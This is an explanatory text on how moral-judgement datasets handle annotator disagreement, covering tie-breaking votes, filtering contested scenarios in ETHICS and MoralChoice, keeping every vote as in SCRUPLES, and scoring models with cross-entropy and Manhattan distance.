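Human checks are most informative when they focus on the labels that a model decided. A random 10% of the 1,000 scenarios in the example would include only about 32 conflicts, too few to measure M's error rate well. People could instead relabel 200 of the 320 conflicts without seeing M's vote. If they also relabelled some of the scenarios without a conflict, the project could estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's error rate by its size.

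## Mistakes, unclear instructions and real moral disagreement

A third vote settles a conflict without showing whether a mistake, unclear instructions or a difference in values caused it. A project can often find the cause by changing one thing at a time and asking the same people again.

### A test for each cause

| Cause | What the project does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Gives the scenario to the same person again later, without showing the first label | The label changes and stays changed |
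| An unclear instruction | Supplies the missing rule or fact | A and B agree |
| A difference in values | Does both | A and B still disagree |

In the nurse example, A chose "not wrong" and B chose "wrong". The project sends the scenario back to both of them a few weeks later, mixed in with others. If A missed the words "though he did" the first time, A will probably notice them and may switch to "wrong". That would resolve the conflict without anyone changing their mind about lying.

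If A gives the same answer again, the project checks whether A and B are answering the same question. If one of them was judging the motive, the project tells both to judge the act. A may also have assumed that the daughter wanted reassurance, while B assumed that she wanted the truth. Adding a sentence about what she asked for might lead them to agree, but it would also change the scenario slightly, so both would have to label it again.

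As in a pilot, the new rule has to clarify the question without answering it. If A and B both read the text correctly and judge the same act on the same assumptions but still disagree, they probably weigh honesty and kindness differently.

Some conflicts don't fit neatly into the table. A careless reader can miss the same words twice, which looks like a firm opinion. Asking A whether the father suffered would reveal the misreading. An annotator who finds the choice very close may change sides from week to week without misreading anything. A conflict can also have two causes, as when A corrects a misreading but still disagrees with B about lying.

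The way a question is put can also influence people's moral judgements. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of framing effect by giving the same people different framings, and strengthened the evidence that some moral judgements are unreliable. If A's answer changes when the project rewords the nurse scenario, the original wording may have been unclear, or A may never have had a settled view.

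### How often people disagree with themselves

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies had up to ten sessions over two weeks, and 52 participants gave enough answers to analyse. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order each time.

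Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs, where nearly everyone chose the same patient, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three pairs that divided people. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

Most of these changes seem more likely to reflect wavering over close decisions than slips. Carelessness should also have affected the easy pairs, including one in which the patients differed on as many details as in the hard pairs. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, which suggests that few of the changes were wrong clicks but doesn't rule out misreading. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they were less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had similar claims to the kidney.

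One of the hard pairs shows how much wavering might contribute to conflicts between people. The first patient had waited longer and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain ten more years of life and be able to work longer hours. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, so two answers from different people would disagree about half the time. Two answers from the same person would disagree roughly 19% of the time, based on the average consistency that Boerstler and colleagues report and how much it varied. On this estimate, wavering accounts for about two-fifths of the disagreement, and differences between people that lasted at least two weeks account for the rest.

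*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found similar instability in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Its 241 participants rated six dilemmas three times, about a week apart, on a scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". On average, 14% switched sides of the scale between the first and second rounds, and 12% between the second and third. Between the first two rounds, the share who switched ranged from 6% for a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for organs to 20% for one about someone who could divert poisonous gas towards one worker instead of five.

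Such dilemmas are deliberately difficult, but people changed sides at similar rates on more ordinary moral questions. Rehren used another team's data on 127 people who had rated general moral statements. Depending on the topic, 10% to 15% of them changed sides over about a year, and 13% to 20% over about two and a half years. However, the longer gaps gave people more time to change their minds for good reasons.

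People who changed sides between the first two rounds were much more likely than others to change again by the third, which returned them to their original side. If they had first changed their minds for good reasons, most of those changes should have lasted. Wavering would produce this pattern, but so would a single slip in the second round. Rehren excluded people who failed attention checks, which makes slips less likely but doesn't rule them out.

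In a labelling project, a reversal rate of 14% means that A and B could give conflicting labels to about one scenario in seven even if they had the same moral leanings.

Annotators can also change a label because they have become better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Each annotator identified techniques such as flattery in 30 dialogues, spent two weeks labelling about 175 others, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch. The task required a lot of interpretation, although annotators were recognising techniques rather than making moral judgements.

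Agreement between an annotator's first and second labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged only 0.44. Agreement between different annotators was somewhat lower, at 0.32 in the first round and 0.33 in the second.

Markiewicz and colleagues attribute some of the changes to growing skill. Annotators often replaced a broad label with a more specific one, and they became faster and more confident. A language model also matched the labels on the main batch slightly better when its examples came from the second round instead of the first. But the same annotators had labelled the main batch after finishing the first round, so the model's improvement may reflect a change in their habits rather than more accurate labels.

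If annotator A switches from "not wrong" to "wrong" on a repeat test, the switch alone doesn't show whether A corrected a slip, wavered, or learned to apply the guidelines better. A third attempt and a short written reason would help distinguish these explanations.

### When a clearer rule ends the conflict

For *CIVICS* (2024), Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues collected 699 statements on subjects such as immigration, disability rights and surrogacy. Five of them labelled the values each statement expressed, with three people assigned to each one. When they met to discuss the difficult cases, they found no significant disagreements. Their labels had differed mostly because they had different labelling habits.

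One statement called for international action against new "LGBTphobic" laws. Two annotators gave it the single label "anti-discrimination", and the third also chose "sexuality equality" and "gender inclusivity". Some annotators labelled only the values that matched particular words in a statement, while others included every value that seemed relevant. They also understood some labels differently, such as "support" and "accessibility" for disability rights. Some statements were hard to label without the text that came before them.

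The team agreed to include every relevant label, wrote definitions, and added missing labels such as "human dignity". Everyone then revised their work and discussed the 156 statements that still had differences. In the end, all three annotators had identical sets of labels for 638 of the 699 statements, which is 91.3%, although the paper reports 93.72%.

A majority vote would have handled the example badly. Two of the three annotators had left out "sexuality equality" and "gender inclusivity", so a vote on each label would have removed both, even though nobody had argued that they were wrong. The team eventually adopted a rule that favoured the third annotator's approach.

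The evidence is limited because the annotators discussed individual cases as well as improving the rules, so some of the final agreement may have come from persuasion. They were also a fairly similar group, all White, aged 25 to 45 and based in the US, the UK or the EU. Above all, they were identifying values in a text, which is easier to agree on than whether the text is right. For example, opponents in an immigration debate can agree that a statement appeals to equality.

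### Disagreements that survive a definition

The evidence on offensive language is different because people were asked for their own reactions. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English social media comments on a five-step scale, where 0 meant not offensive at all. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). Differences between regions remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender and socio-economic status, one at a time.

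The study also included something close to the test for unclear instructions. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own understanding. Regional differences were smaller among those with the definition (the test statistic was 15.22 instead of 18.95), so some of the disagreement may have been about what "offensive" meant. Clear regional differences remained even with the definition.

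Differences in values may not explain all of the remaining disagreement. The definition used words such as "rude" and "hurtful", which people can understand differently. Participants reported a high level of English, but they may still have read slang or sarcasm differently.

Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions, so recruiting one person from each region would be a poor way to capture the range of opinion. People who cared more than others in their country about protecting people from harm tended to find the comments more offensive, which suggests that moral values matter. But the effect was small, and the 39.5% would also include non-moral habits, such as a reluctance to use the top of the scale.

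*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset of ratings from the same participants, so its results aren't independent confirmation, but they show how a stored label could depend on region. One comment asked whether growing public support for things like abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most participants in the Arab countries, India and Singapore, Latin America, and North America found it offensive, while most in the other four regions did not. A project that recruited in only one region could have stored either label without noticing the disagreement.

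However, a regional majority could be based on as few as three people's votes. If opinion on a comment were evenly divided in every region and three people voted in each, the eight majorities would split four to four 27% of the time by chance. The average ratings across thousands of comments are much better evidence of regional differences than any single comment.

The participants could also choose "I do not understand this message". They did so about 6% of the time in North America, Western Europe and Oceania, and about 2% of the time in sub-Saharan Africa. Without that option, they would have had to guess, and their guesses would have looked like opinions.

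### Does every scenario have a correct label?

The usual argument for a third vote assumes that each scenario has a correct label. This assumption is reasonable for slips and for scenarios that the guidelines clearly cover. But if A and B disagree only over values, it isn't obvious that either has made a mistake.

Linguists call a disagreement in which nobody is mistaken a "faultless disagreement". Feyen, Mari and Portner (2023), in *Pragmatic Annotation of Articles Related to Police Brutality*, give the example of two people who disagree about whether they like pork belly. They note that linguists often compare moral words such as "good" and "wrong" with words about taste such as "tasty". They also describe faultless disagreement as a matter of degree, which affects how far the comparison holds. Two people who disagree about a white lie may each find the other's view reasonable, but few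 people would find it reasonable to see nothing wrong with torture.

Many people think morality is more than a matter of taste. Rehren cites a study in which participants treated moral statements as almost as objective as statements of physical fact. But the way people talk about morality doesn't show whether moral truths exist. Disagreement doesn't rule them out, since people also disagree about history and medicine.

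A labelling project doesn't have to resolve this, but any error rate it estimates from conflicts will count sincere differences in values as mistakes.

### Three claims a final label can make

A final label of "wrong" on the nurse scenario could mean that the project's guidelines require it, that most people in a named population would choose it, or that the nurse acted wrongly. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, the guidelines might count every deliberate falsehood as wrong, even though most adults in the country would find this one acceptable. Either judgment could be mistaken about what the nurse should have done.

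A third vote is best suited to labels meant to show what the guidelines require, because the third labeller can correct a slip by either of the first two. But if the guidelines don't cover a case, such as a comforting lie, the third labeller can only fall back on personal opinion, and the label no longer shows what the guidelines require.

A third vote is only weak evidence of what most people would choose, because three people are a tiny sample and may not come from the population in question. The *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, a collection of tweets labelled for the moral concerns they express, had 13 annotators, all students at one American university. Ten of them described themselves as at least slightly liberal. Their majority vote can't be taken as the view of the American public.

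If a label is meant to record what is morally right, a third vote helps only if annotators are more likely to be right than wrong about the moral question. Someone who believes in moral truths might well think that people usually are right, at least in easy cases, but the vote provides no evidence of this.

### Running the procedure twice

If a label is supposed to report the majority view, we can ask how often a second team would get the same result. Suppose 60% of a population would call the nurse's lie "wrong", and a project draws its three annotators from that population at random. By the majority formula for three votes, the final label will be "wrong" 64.8% of the time. Another project then repeats the whole procedure with three new people. The chance that the two projects store different labels is:

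2 × 0.648 × 0.352 = 0.456

So the two projects would disagree on 45.6% of scenarios like this one. Different levels of support for "wrong" give these results:

| Share of the population that says "wrong" | Final label is "wrong" | Two runs differ | Two single annotators differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 26.4% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 5.4% | 18.0% |

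The procedure makes a label much more repeatable than a single annotator's when 90% of people agree, but makes almost no difference when 60% agree. The third vote therefore improves repeatability least on closely divided scenarios, where it is most likely to be needed. A project would need to ask about 65 people to find the majority view 95% of the time with a 60–40 split.

Many of these divided scenarios never reach a third annotator. When the population splits 60–40, A and B agree 52% of the time. In 16% of all cases, they agree on the minority answer, and it becomes the final label.

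Every annotator in this calculation has read everything correctly, applied the rules properly and reported a sincere view, but the final label still depends heavily on who was working that day. Using the same three people for both runs would remove only some of the variation, because people tend to waver on close decisions.

### Can a majority decide what is right?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that it can't. They were criticising Delphi, a 2021 model that Jiang and colleagues had trained on a large collection of human judgements. Delphi could produce a moral verdict for almost any short description, and it labelled killing a bear as wrong but killing a bear to save your child as okay.

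Talat and colleagues compare this approach with a well-known contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the actual weight, which anyone could check. They argue that moral questions have no answer that can be checked in this way, so averaging opinions about them treats the common view as the correct one.

Talat and colleagues also point out that majorities can hold unjust views. In some parts of Europe, most people are prejudiced against Roma, and a model trained on local opinion could learn that prejudice. Many people once defended slavery, and their societies came to reject it partly because others disagreed. Talat and colleagues therefore see debate as an essential part of ethics. They call turning existing opinions into verdicts with a model "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a way to challenge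 the result.

In the original Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues had already taken a different view, presenting the model as descriptive, meant to capture how people judge everyday situations and not to establish moral truths. They thought that applying ethical theories directly to complicated real situations would be arbitrary and simplistic. The public demonstration warned users not to treat the model's answers as advice.

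Talat and colleagues reply that "it's wrong" is a moral ruling, whatever the makers intended. They also find the description inconsistent with the Delphi paper's discussion of teaching morality to machines. And they see a problem with Jiang and colleagues' praise for the diversity of the judgements in their data, because a single set of moral rules can't agree with all the conflicting opinions that a survey ought to include.

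This is a strong case against treating a majority label as moral truth, but a weaker one against labels that only describe opinion. Talat and colleagues accept that such data might be useful for describing opinion if researchers justified the method against existing ones such as surveys. A label that meant "most of these crowdworkers called this wrong in 2021" would avoid much of their criticism, but the reason to train a model to follow it would be less obvious.

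Someone could object that an AI system dealing with people will follow some norms in any case, and that majority opinion is a fairer source of them than its developer's preferences. Talat and colleagues would rather people design specific safeguards and remain accountable for them. They compare these safeguards to a seat belt, which protects passengers without understanding ethics. Such safeguards work well against dangers that designers can foresee, but it is less clear how they would help a system asked for advice about the nurse.

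A benchmark doesn't give verdicts to the public as Delphi did, but the same concern applies if developers adjust a model to raise its score, because this moves the model's answers towards the stored labels.

### Instructions that prescribe one view or record many

A project can decide before labelling begins which claim its labels should support. Röttger and colleagues (2022) contrast two kinds of guidelines. With prescriptive guidelines, a project asks annotators to apply one view consistently, whatever they personally think. With descriptive guidelines, it asks for their own views, so that the dataset records a range of beliefs.

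For the nurse scenario, a prescriptive instruction might be "Label any deliberate falsehood 'wrong' unless it prevents serious harm". If A and B still disagree, one of them has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, perhaps because it leaves open whether grief counts as serious harm. A third vote can correct the label if someone misapplied the rule, but an unclear rule needs rewriting. If this works, the labels will be consistent, though they will reflect the moral view of whoever wrote the rule.

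A descriptive instruction might be "Do you think the nurse acted wrongly?" If A and B disagree now, both answers are useful information about what people think. C's answer adds a little more, but choosing the majority answer as the only label discards part of what the project set out to collect. (A project can avoid this by storing all the votes.)

Problems arise when a project mixes the two approaches. For *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues trained students to recognise ten categories of moral concern, including care, betrayal and purity. At first, the students discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. The team told them to aim for consistency, but not to use shortcuts that would increase agreement at the expense of their own judgement. The team feared that emphasising agreement too much would inflate it and hide natural variation.

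That concern is sensible, but it makes a two-to-one split hard to interpret, because the dissenting student may have forgotten part of the training or exercised the kind of judgement the team wanted to preserve.

The team then reduced the votes to a majority label, counting a category as present if at least half the annotators had chosen it, so a tie was enough. Suppose each annotator independently has a 30% chance of seeing a concern with purity in a certain tweet. At least two of three annotators will see it 21.6% of the time, and at least two of four will see it 34.8% of the time. Almost all the tweets in the hate-speech collection had three annotators, while most of those about the 2016 US election had four. Purity could therefore appear more common in the election tweets even if annotators saw it equally often in both collections.

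## Dropping contested scenarios or keeping every vote

A project can avoid choosing a single label when annotators disagree over values. It can drop the scenario and include only cases with broad agreement, or it can store all the votes and score models against them.

### The rules of the ETHICS dataset

The case for dropping contested scenarios is that a single label is fair when nearly everyone would choose it. A model that calls a scenario "not wrong" when almost everyone calls it "wrong" has probably made a mistake, whatever one thinks about moral truth.

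In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which has more than 130,000 examples. They wanted only clear-cut cases. The labels assume ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. The researchers also avoided asking for scenarios on divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

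Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote most of the scenarios. Other workers then relabelled them, and the team threw out those with too little agreement:

| Part of the dataset | What the label records | Who judged it | Rule for keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 5 workers | At least 4 agree |
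| Deontology (duties) | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a role, is reasonable | 5 workers | At least 4 agree |
| Commonsense morality, short | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | 5 workers | At least 4 agree |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits the person described | 3 workers | All 3 agree |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it | 7 workers | A majority agrees with every comparison between neighbouring scenarios in a set |
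| Commonsense morality, long | Whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong | Reddit users | At least 100 votes, with at least 95% for one verdict |

For the Reddit posts, the team added up the upvotes on every comment that gave a clear verdict.

### What four out of five lets through

Suppose a share *s* of the population would call a scenario "wrong", and five workers drawn at random label it independently. At least four of them will agree, on either label, with probability:

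*s*⁵ + 5*s*⁴(1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*)⁵ + 5(1 − *s*)⁴*s*

The next table compares this with the rule that all three workers must agree.

| How the population divides | Passes four of five | Passes three of three |
|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 98% | 86% |
| 80–20 | 74% | 52% |
| 60–40 | 42% | 28% |
| 50–50 | 37.5% | 25% |

The four-of-five rule keeps nearly all the clear scenarios, but also more than a third of those that divide people evenly. When the population splits 60–40, about one in five of the scenarios that pass get the minority's label, because four or five of the workers happened to hold the minority view.

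The effect on a whole dataset depends on how many candidate scenarios are contested. If 800 out of 1,000 candidates split 95–5 and 200 split 60–40, the rule keeps about 782 of the clear ones and 85 of the contested ones. The contested share falls from 20% to about 10%, which is an improvement, but the 85 contested scenarios that remain now look as settled as the rest.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify whether the four workers also had to match the label the scenario's writer intended. If so, a scenario that divides people evenly would pass only about 19% of the time.

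ETHICS may have done better than these figures suggest. Ten workers from India relabelled each short commonsense scenario in the test set, and their majority matched the stored label 93.9% of the time. If all the mismatches came from scenarios that split 60–40 in both countries, such scenarios would make up about 17% of that part of the test set. The true share is probably lower, since the researchers suspect that many mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings. Avoiding divisive subjects from the start may have helped more than the vote.

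A larger panel would filter much better. If 20 people labelled each scenario and 18 had to agree, 92% of the 95–5 scenarios would pass but only 0.4% of the 60–40 ones, at four times the labelling cost. The Reddit rule is stricter still, since a post that divided readers 80–20 would almost never get 95 of 100 independent votes for one verdict. But Reddit votes aren't independent, because people vote on comments they have just read, often after seeing which are popular.

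### What a filtered dataset no longer tests

A model can score 100% on a dataset of clear cases without having to weigh two serious considerations against each other or recognise that people disagree. Someone who asks whether the nurse was right to tell a comforting lie might be better served by hearing that people are divided than by a confident verdict, and accuracy on clear cases doesn't measure whether a model would tell them so.

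Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 long Reddit posts on which 40% to 60% of the votes went to one verdict, to check whether models were less certain about these posts than about clear ones. When one contentious post and one clear post were paired at random, the models of 2020 were less certain about the contentious one only 53% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Those models are long out of date, but the test is still sensible.

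The filter also removes some subjects more than others. A dataset without scenarios about mercy killing or capital punishment may still have plenty about theft and broken promises, so a high score on it isn't good evidence that a model handles end-of-life questions well.

Dropping contested scenarios is also hard to undo. According to the ETHICS documentation, the team didn't save the raw data, so later researchers can't separate the scenarios that passed four to one from those that passed five to none.

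### Keeping contested scenarios in a separate set

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues separated clear scenarios from contested ones. Each scenario in their dataset, MoralChoice, describes a situation and offers two actions. For the "low-ambiguity" set, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios and the researchers removed duplicates and incoherent ones. Three annotators then judged whether one action was clearly preferable, and the majority decided. This left 687 scenarios, including one in which a driver can either slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate.

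In this vote, each annotator judges whether the scenario is clear, which means predicting whether people would disagree about it. The vote doesn't measure actual disagreement, and it can let unclear scenarios through. If only 40% of people think the better action is obvious, a majority of three annotators will still say so 35% of the time.

The "high-ambiguity" set has 680 scenarios, such as deciding whether to help a terminally ill mother die. The researchers wrote 100 examples by hand, used a language model to produce 2,000 more, and removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios. Three annotators labelled which moral rules each action broke, from a list of ten that includes "do not kill" and "do not deceive". Nobody asked them which action was better, so there are no votes to check the researchers' own judgement that these scenarios divide people.

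That isn't a serious problem for this study, because Scherrer and colleagues didn't mark any answer to these scenarios as correct. They measured how consistently each model chose an action when they reworded the question or reordered the options. Most models of the time were uncertain, but several large commercial ones had clear and largely similar preferences. A benchmark that dropped contested scenarios would have missed this.

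A later study filtered the high-ambiguity set again. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, wanted to know whether details such as a family relationship make models more willing to break a rule. They kept 544 of the 680 scenarios, those on which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule in question. The other 136 fell into three groups:

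- In 65 scenarios, annotators agreed that neither action broke the rule.
- In 29, they agreed that both did.
- In 42, they reached no agreement about at least one of the actions.

So most of the excluded scenarios had plenty of agreement but didn't fit the study's design. People can agree that helping someone die breaks the rule against killing and still disagree about whether it is right. The filter removed doubt about the facts of each case but kept the moral conflict, which is a good way to combine the two approaches.

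Sauter and Schirmer also collected people's choices on 20 of the scenarios, and put a scenario in a separate "ambiguous" category when 40% to 60% of respondents chose to break the rule. But each of the 132 participants saw only one of four versions of a scenario, so about 33 people judged each version. With 33 votes, a question that divides the population evenly would fall outside the 40–60% band about 30% of the time.

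### Keeping every vote

The best argument for keeping every vote is that later users can still calculate a majority label, apply a four-of-five rule or a stricter one, or study the disagreement itself. They cannot recover the votes from majority labels or a filtered set of scenarios.

In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) kept 626,714 judgements on 32,766 anecdotes from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each judgement is one of five verdicts: the poster was wrong, the other person was wrong, everyone was, nobody was, or more information is needed. Unlike the ETHICS team, they ignored upvotes and counted only the verdicts in direct replies to the post, which reduces the influence of popular comments.

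Half the anecdotes have eight judgements or fewer, while some have thousands. A separate part of the dataset has 10,000 pairs of short actions, and five workers marked the less ethical action in each pair.

Lourie and colleagues wanted models to predict how a community would divide, as well as which side would win. A model can't learn from a single label that the nurse's lie will split opinion.

### Scoring a model against the votes

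To be scored this way, a model has to give a probability for each label. Researchers can read the probabilities from the model directly, or ask the same question many times and count the answers.

Suppose ten people judge the nurse scenario, and six say "not wrong" and four say "wrong". If a model gives "not wrong" a probability of *q*, its cross-entropy is:

−(0.6 × ln *q* + 0.4 × ln(1 − *q*))

A lower score is better, and a model's score rises when it gives a low probability to a label that many people chose. Another measure, Manhattan distance, adds up the gaps between the forecast and the vote share for each label. If the model forecasts 90% "not wrong" and 60% of people chose that label, the gap is 0.3 for each of the two labels, so the distance is 0.6.

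| Forecast for "not wrong" | Matches the majority label | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| 90% | yes | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| 50% | tie | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| 10% | no | 1.42 | 1.0 |

The first two forecasts score the same on accuracy. On the other two measures, the overconfident forecast of 90% scores worse than a forecast of 50%, which picks no side.

Cross-entropy is awkward because the perfect forecast scores 0.67 here instead of 0, and a model gets an infinite penalty if it gives zero probability to a label that even one person chose. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in predicting disagreement whose organisers dropped cross-entropy for similar reasons. They used Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for ordered scales. Wasserstein distance measures how far a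 forecast would have to move to match the votes. If everyone chose "slightly wrong", a forecast of "wrong" would be a smaller mistake than a forecast of "extremely wrong".

### Is there a pass mark?

One objection to scoring against votes is that the result is harder to interpret than an accuracy of, say, 95%. A cross-entropy of 0.74 means little by itself, because the lowest possible value depends on how divided people are.

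Lourie and colleagues answer this by estimating the best possible score. They imagine a forecaster who knows exactly what share of people would choose each verdict on each anecdote, but not which people happened to vote. No model could reliably do better. The true shares are unknown, so they estimate the forecaster's score as follows:

1. They use the vote counts from the whole dataset to estimate how common different degrees of division are.
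2. They combine this with the votes on each anecdote to get a range of plausible shares. If every possible split were equally common, for example, a vote of three to none would suggest about 80% support, not 100%.
3. They calculate the forecaster's average score over that range.

In a simulation with only three annotators per item, the estimated cross-entropy was within about 1% of the true value. These were the results on the two test sets:

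| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Anecdotes, five verdicts | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| Best model in 2021 | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.742 | 0.498 |

The estimate also shows a problem with ordinary scores. Lourie and colleagues calculated F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that here gives each verdict equal weight, against the most popular verdict on each anecdote. Even their ideal forecaster would reach only 0.707, because many anecdotes have so few votes that the winning verdict often depends on who replied. People scored 0.490, but this doesn't mean they judged badly, since one person's honest opinion on a divisive anecdote will often be in the minority.

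The best possible score shows how much a model can still improve. But neither that score nor a majority label determines how close the model must come before it is good enough to use, so somebody still has to decide whether a score of 83%, for example, is acceptable.

### Why three votes aren't enough

Suppose 60% of people would say "not wrong" about the nurse. Three votes can only give shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the observed share will be off by 23 percentage points on average. With 32 votes, the average error falls to about 7 points.

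Tie-breaking makes the recorded vote shares slightly less accurate. When C votes only if the first two annotators disagree, many scenarios are recorded as two votes to none and count as 100% agreement. If an answer's true share is 80%, its recorded share will average about 83%.

Small panels also create a problem for Manhattan distance. Suppose 80% of people would say "wrong" and three of them vote. All three will say "wrong" slightly more than half the time. A model that forecasts 100% will have an average distance of 0.400, while a model that forecasts the correct 80% will have 0.410, so the measure rewards exaggeration. With cross-entropy, the true share gets the best score on average however few votes there are, so it may be the better choice for the small panels that moral datasets usually have.

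### Results from 2025

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. They kept all 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma, and asked each model about each dilemma once for every human judgement of it. They measured the gap between the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable and the share of model answers that did.

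The average gap was 0.25 for the best single models, which came from OpenAI, and 0.22 for a panel of ten models. Models came close to people's judgments when at least 90% of commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for OpenAI's models. When people were split, even the best models often gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

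Chance explains part of this. With 32 answers on each side, a model with the same leanings as the commenters would still show a gap of about 0.10 on an evenly divided dilemma. Another part may arise because the people and the models read slightly different texts. Russo and colleagues had a language model retell the original posts to stop models from recalling them. Neither effect seems large enough to account for a gap of 0.3 on divided dilemmas when the gap on clear ones was much smaller.

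This is the best evidence against relying on filtered datasets alone. A model tested only on scenarios with 90% agreement would have looked well aligned with people, and the test would have missed how it behaved on the rest. Russo and colleagues suggest that people probably need advice most on the divided cases. The models they tested are no longer current, so the size of the gap may have changed.

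They also tried to narrow the gap by prompting. The top ten values accounted for 81.6% of the values that models mentioned in their reasons, compared with 35.2% for people. They therefore gave models sets of values drawn from those people had mentioned on similar topics, and report that this improved alignment by 64.3%.

The 2025 competition covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. None of these is a moral task, but the methods could apply to moral tasks too. Teams could predict the share of votes for each label or what each annotator would say. Sorensen and Choi explain in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) that, for the second task, a system receives the annotator's earlier labels and may also use demographic information.

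Predicting individual annotators' labels was useful for predicting the group's. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed a language model examples of each annotator's past labels, had it predict that person's next one, and pooled the predictions into vote shares. These forecasts were competitive with other methods. Leonardelli and colleagues report that another team found that asking a model several times and averaging the answers reliably helped. A third team found that nationality and ethnicity were the most useful facts about an annotator, but warned about relying on them. On a moral question, relying on them could easily mean guessing someone's opinion from their background.

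Keeping every vote can improve training as well as scoring. When Lourie and colleagues trained models on all the votes instead of the majority verdict, most versions predicted vote shares slightly better. On the pairs of actions, cross-entropy fell from 0.578 to 0.570 for the stronger of two models. The version that did not improve treated every vote on the anecdotes as a separate example, so a few heavily discussed posts dominated the training.

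### Slips stored as opinions

A more serious objection is that a file of votes contains mistakes as well as opinions. Suppose everyone who reads a scenario properly thinks it is wrong, but each annotator makes a mistake 10% of the time. Three votes will then be split in 27% of such scenarios, and a model that correctly predicts full agreement will lose points. Majority voting would have corrected most of these mistakes.

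Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, tried to find unreliable labels automatically. They used three collections of tweets, news articles and Reddit comments that annotators had labelled for moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. They compared two measures:

- Entropy measures how divided the annotators were on a text. It is 0 when they all agree, and 0.67 for a six-to-four split. Removing texts with high entropy amounts to dropping contested items.
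- The silhouette coefficient applies to a single annotator's label. A language model turns each text into a point in space, so that similar texts lie close together. The coefficient compares the text's average distance *a* from other texts with the same label and its average distance *b* from texts with the nearest different label. It equals (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two.

Suppose one annotator labels a tweet "purity", but the tweet's average distance is 0.8 from other "purity" tweets and only 0.5 from "harm" tweets. The coefficient is (0.5 − 0.8) / 0.8, or about −0.38, which suggests that the label doesn't fit. The team could then remove this label and keep the tweet's other labels.

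Removing the labels with the lowest coefficients improved a model's ability to predict the majority label in all three collections, whereas removing data at random did not. Removing texts with high entropy helped clearly on the tweets and slightly on the Reddit comments. It did not help on the news articles, because each annotator looked for only one moral concern and many passages therefore had a single label. These passages had an entropy of 0, the same as if several annotators had agreed perfectly.

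Part of these improvements may come from an easier test, because Mokhberian and colleagues filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Testing on unfiltered data would have shown how much the model itself had improved.

Like the Dawid-Skene method, the silhouette coefficient can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual opinion. In one of the paper's examples, a tweet welcoming the arrest of six police officers, the labels depend on whether the annotator supports the police. Mokhberian and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest removing data in a way that preserves the balance between groups or protects labels given by minorities. It would be safer to send the flagged labels back to the people who gave them.

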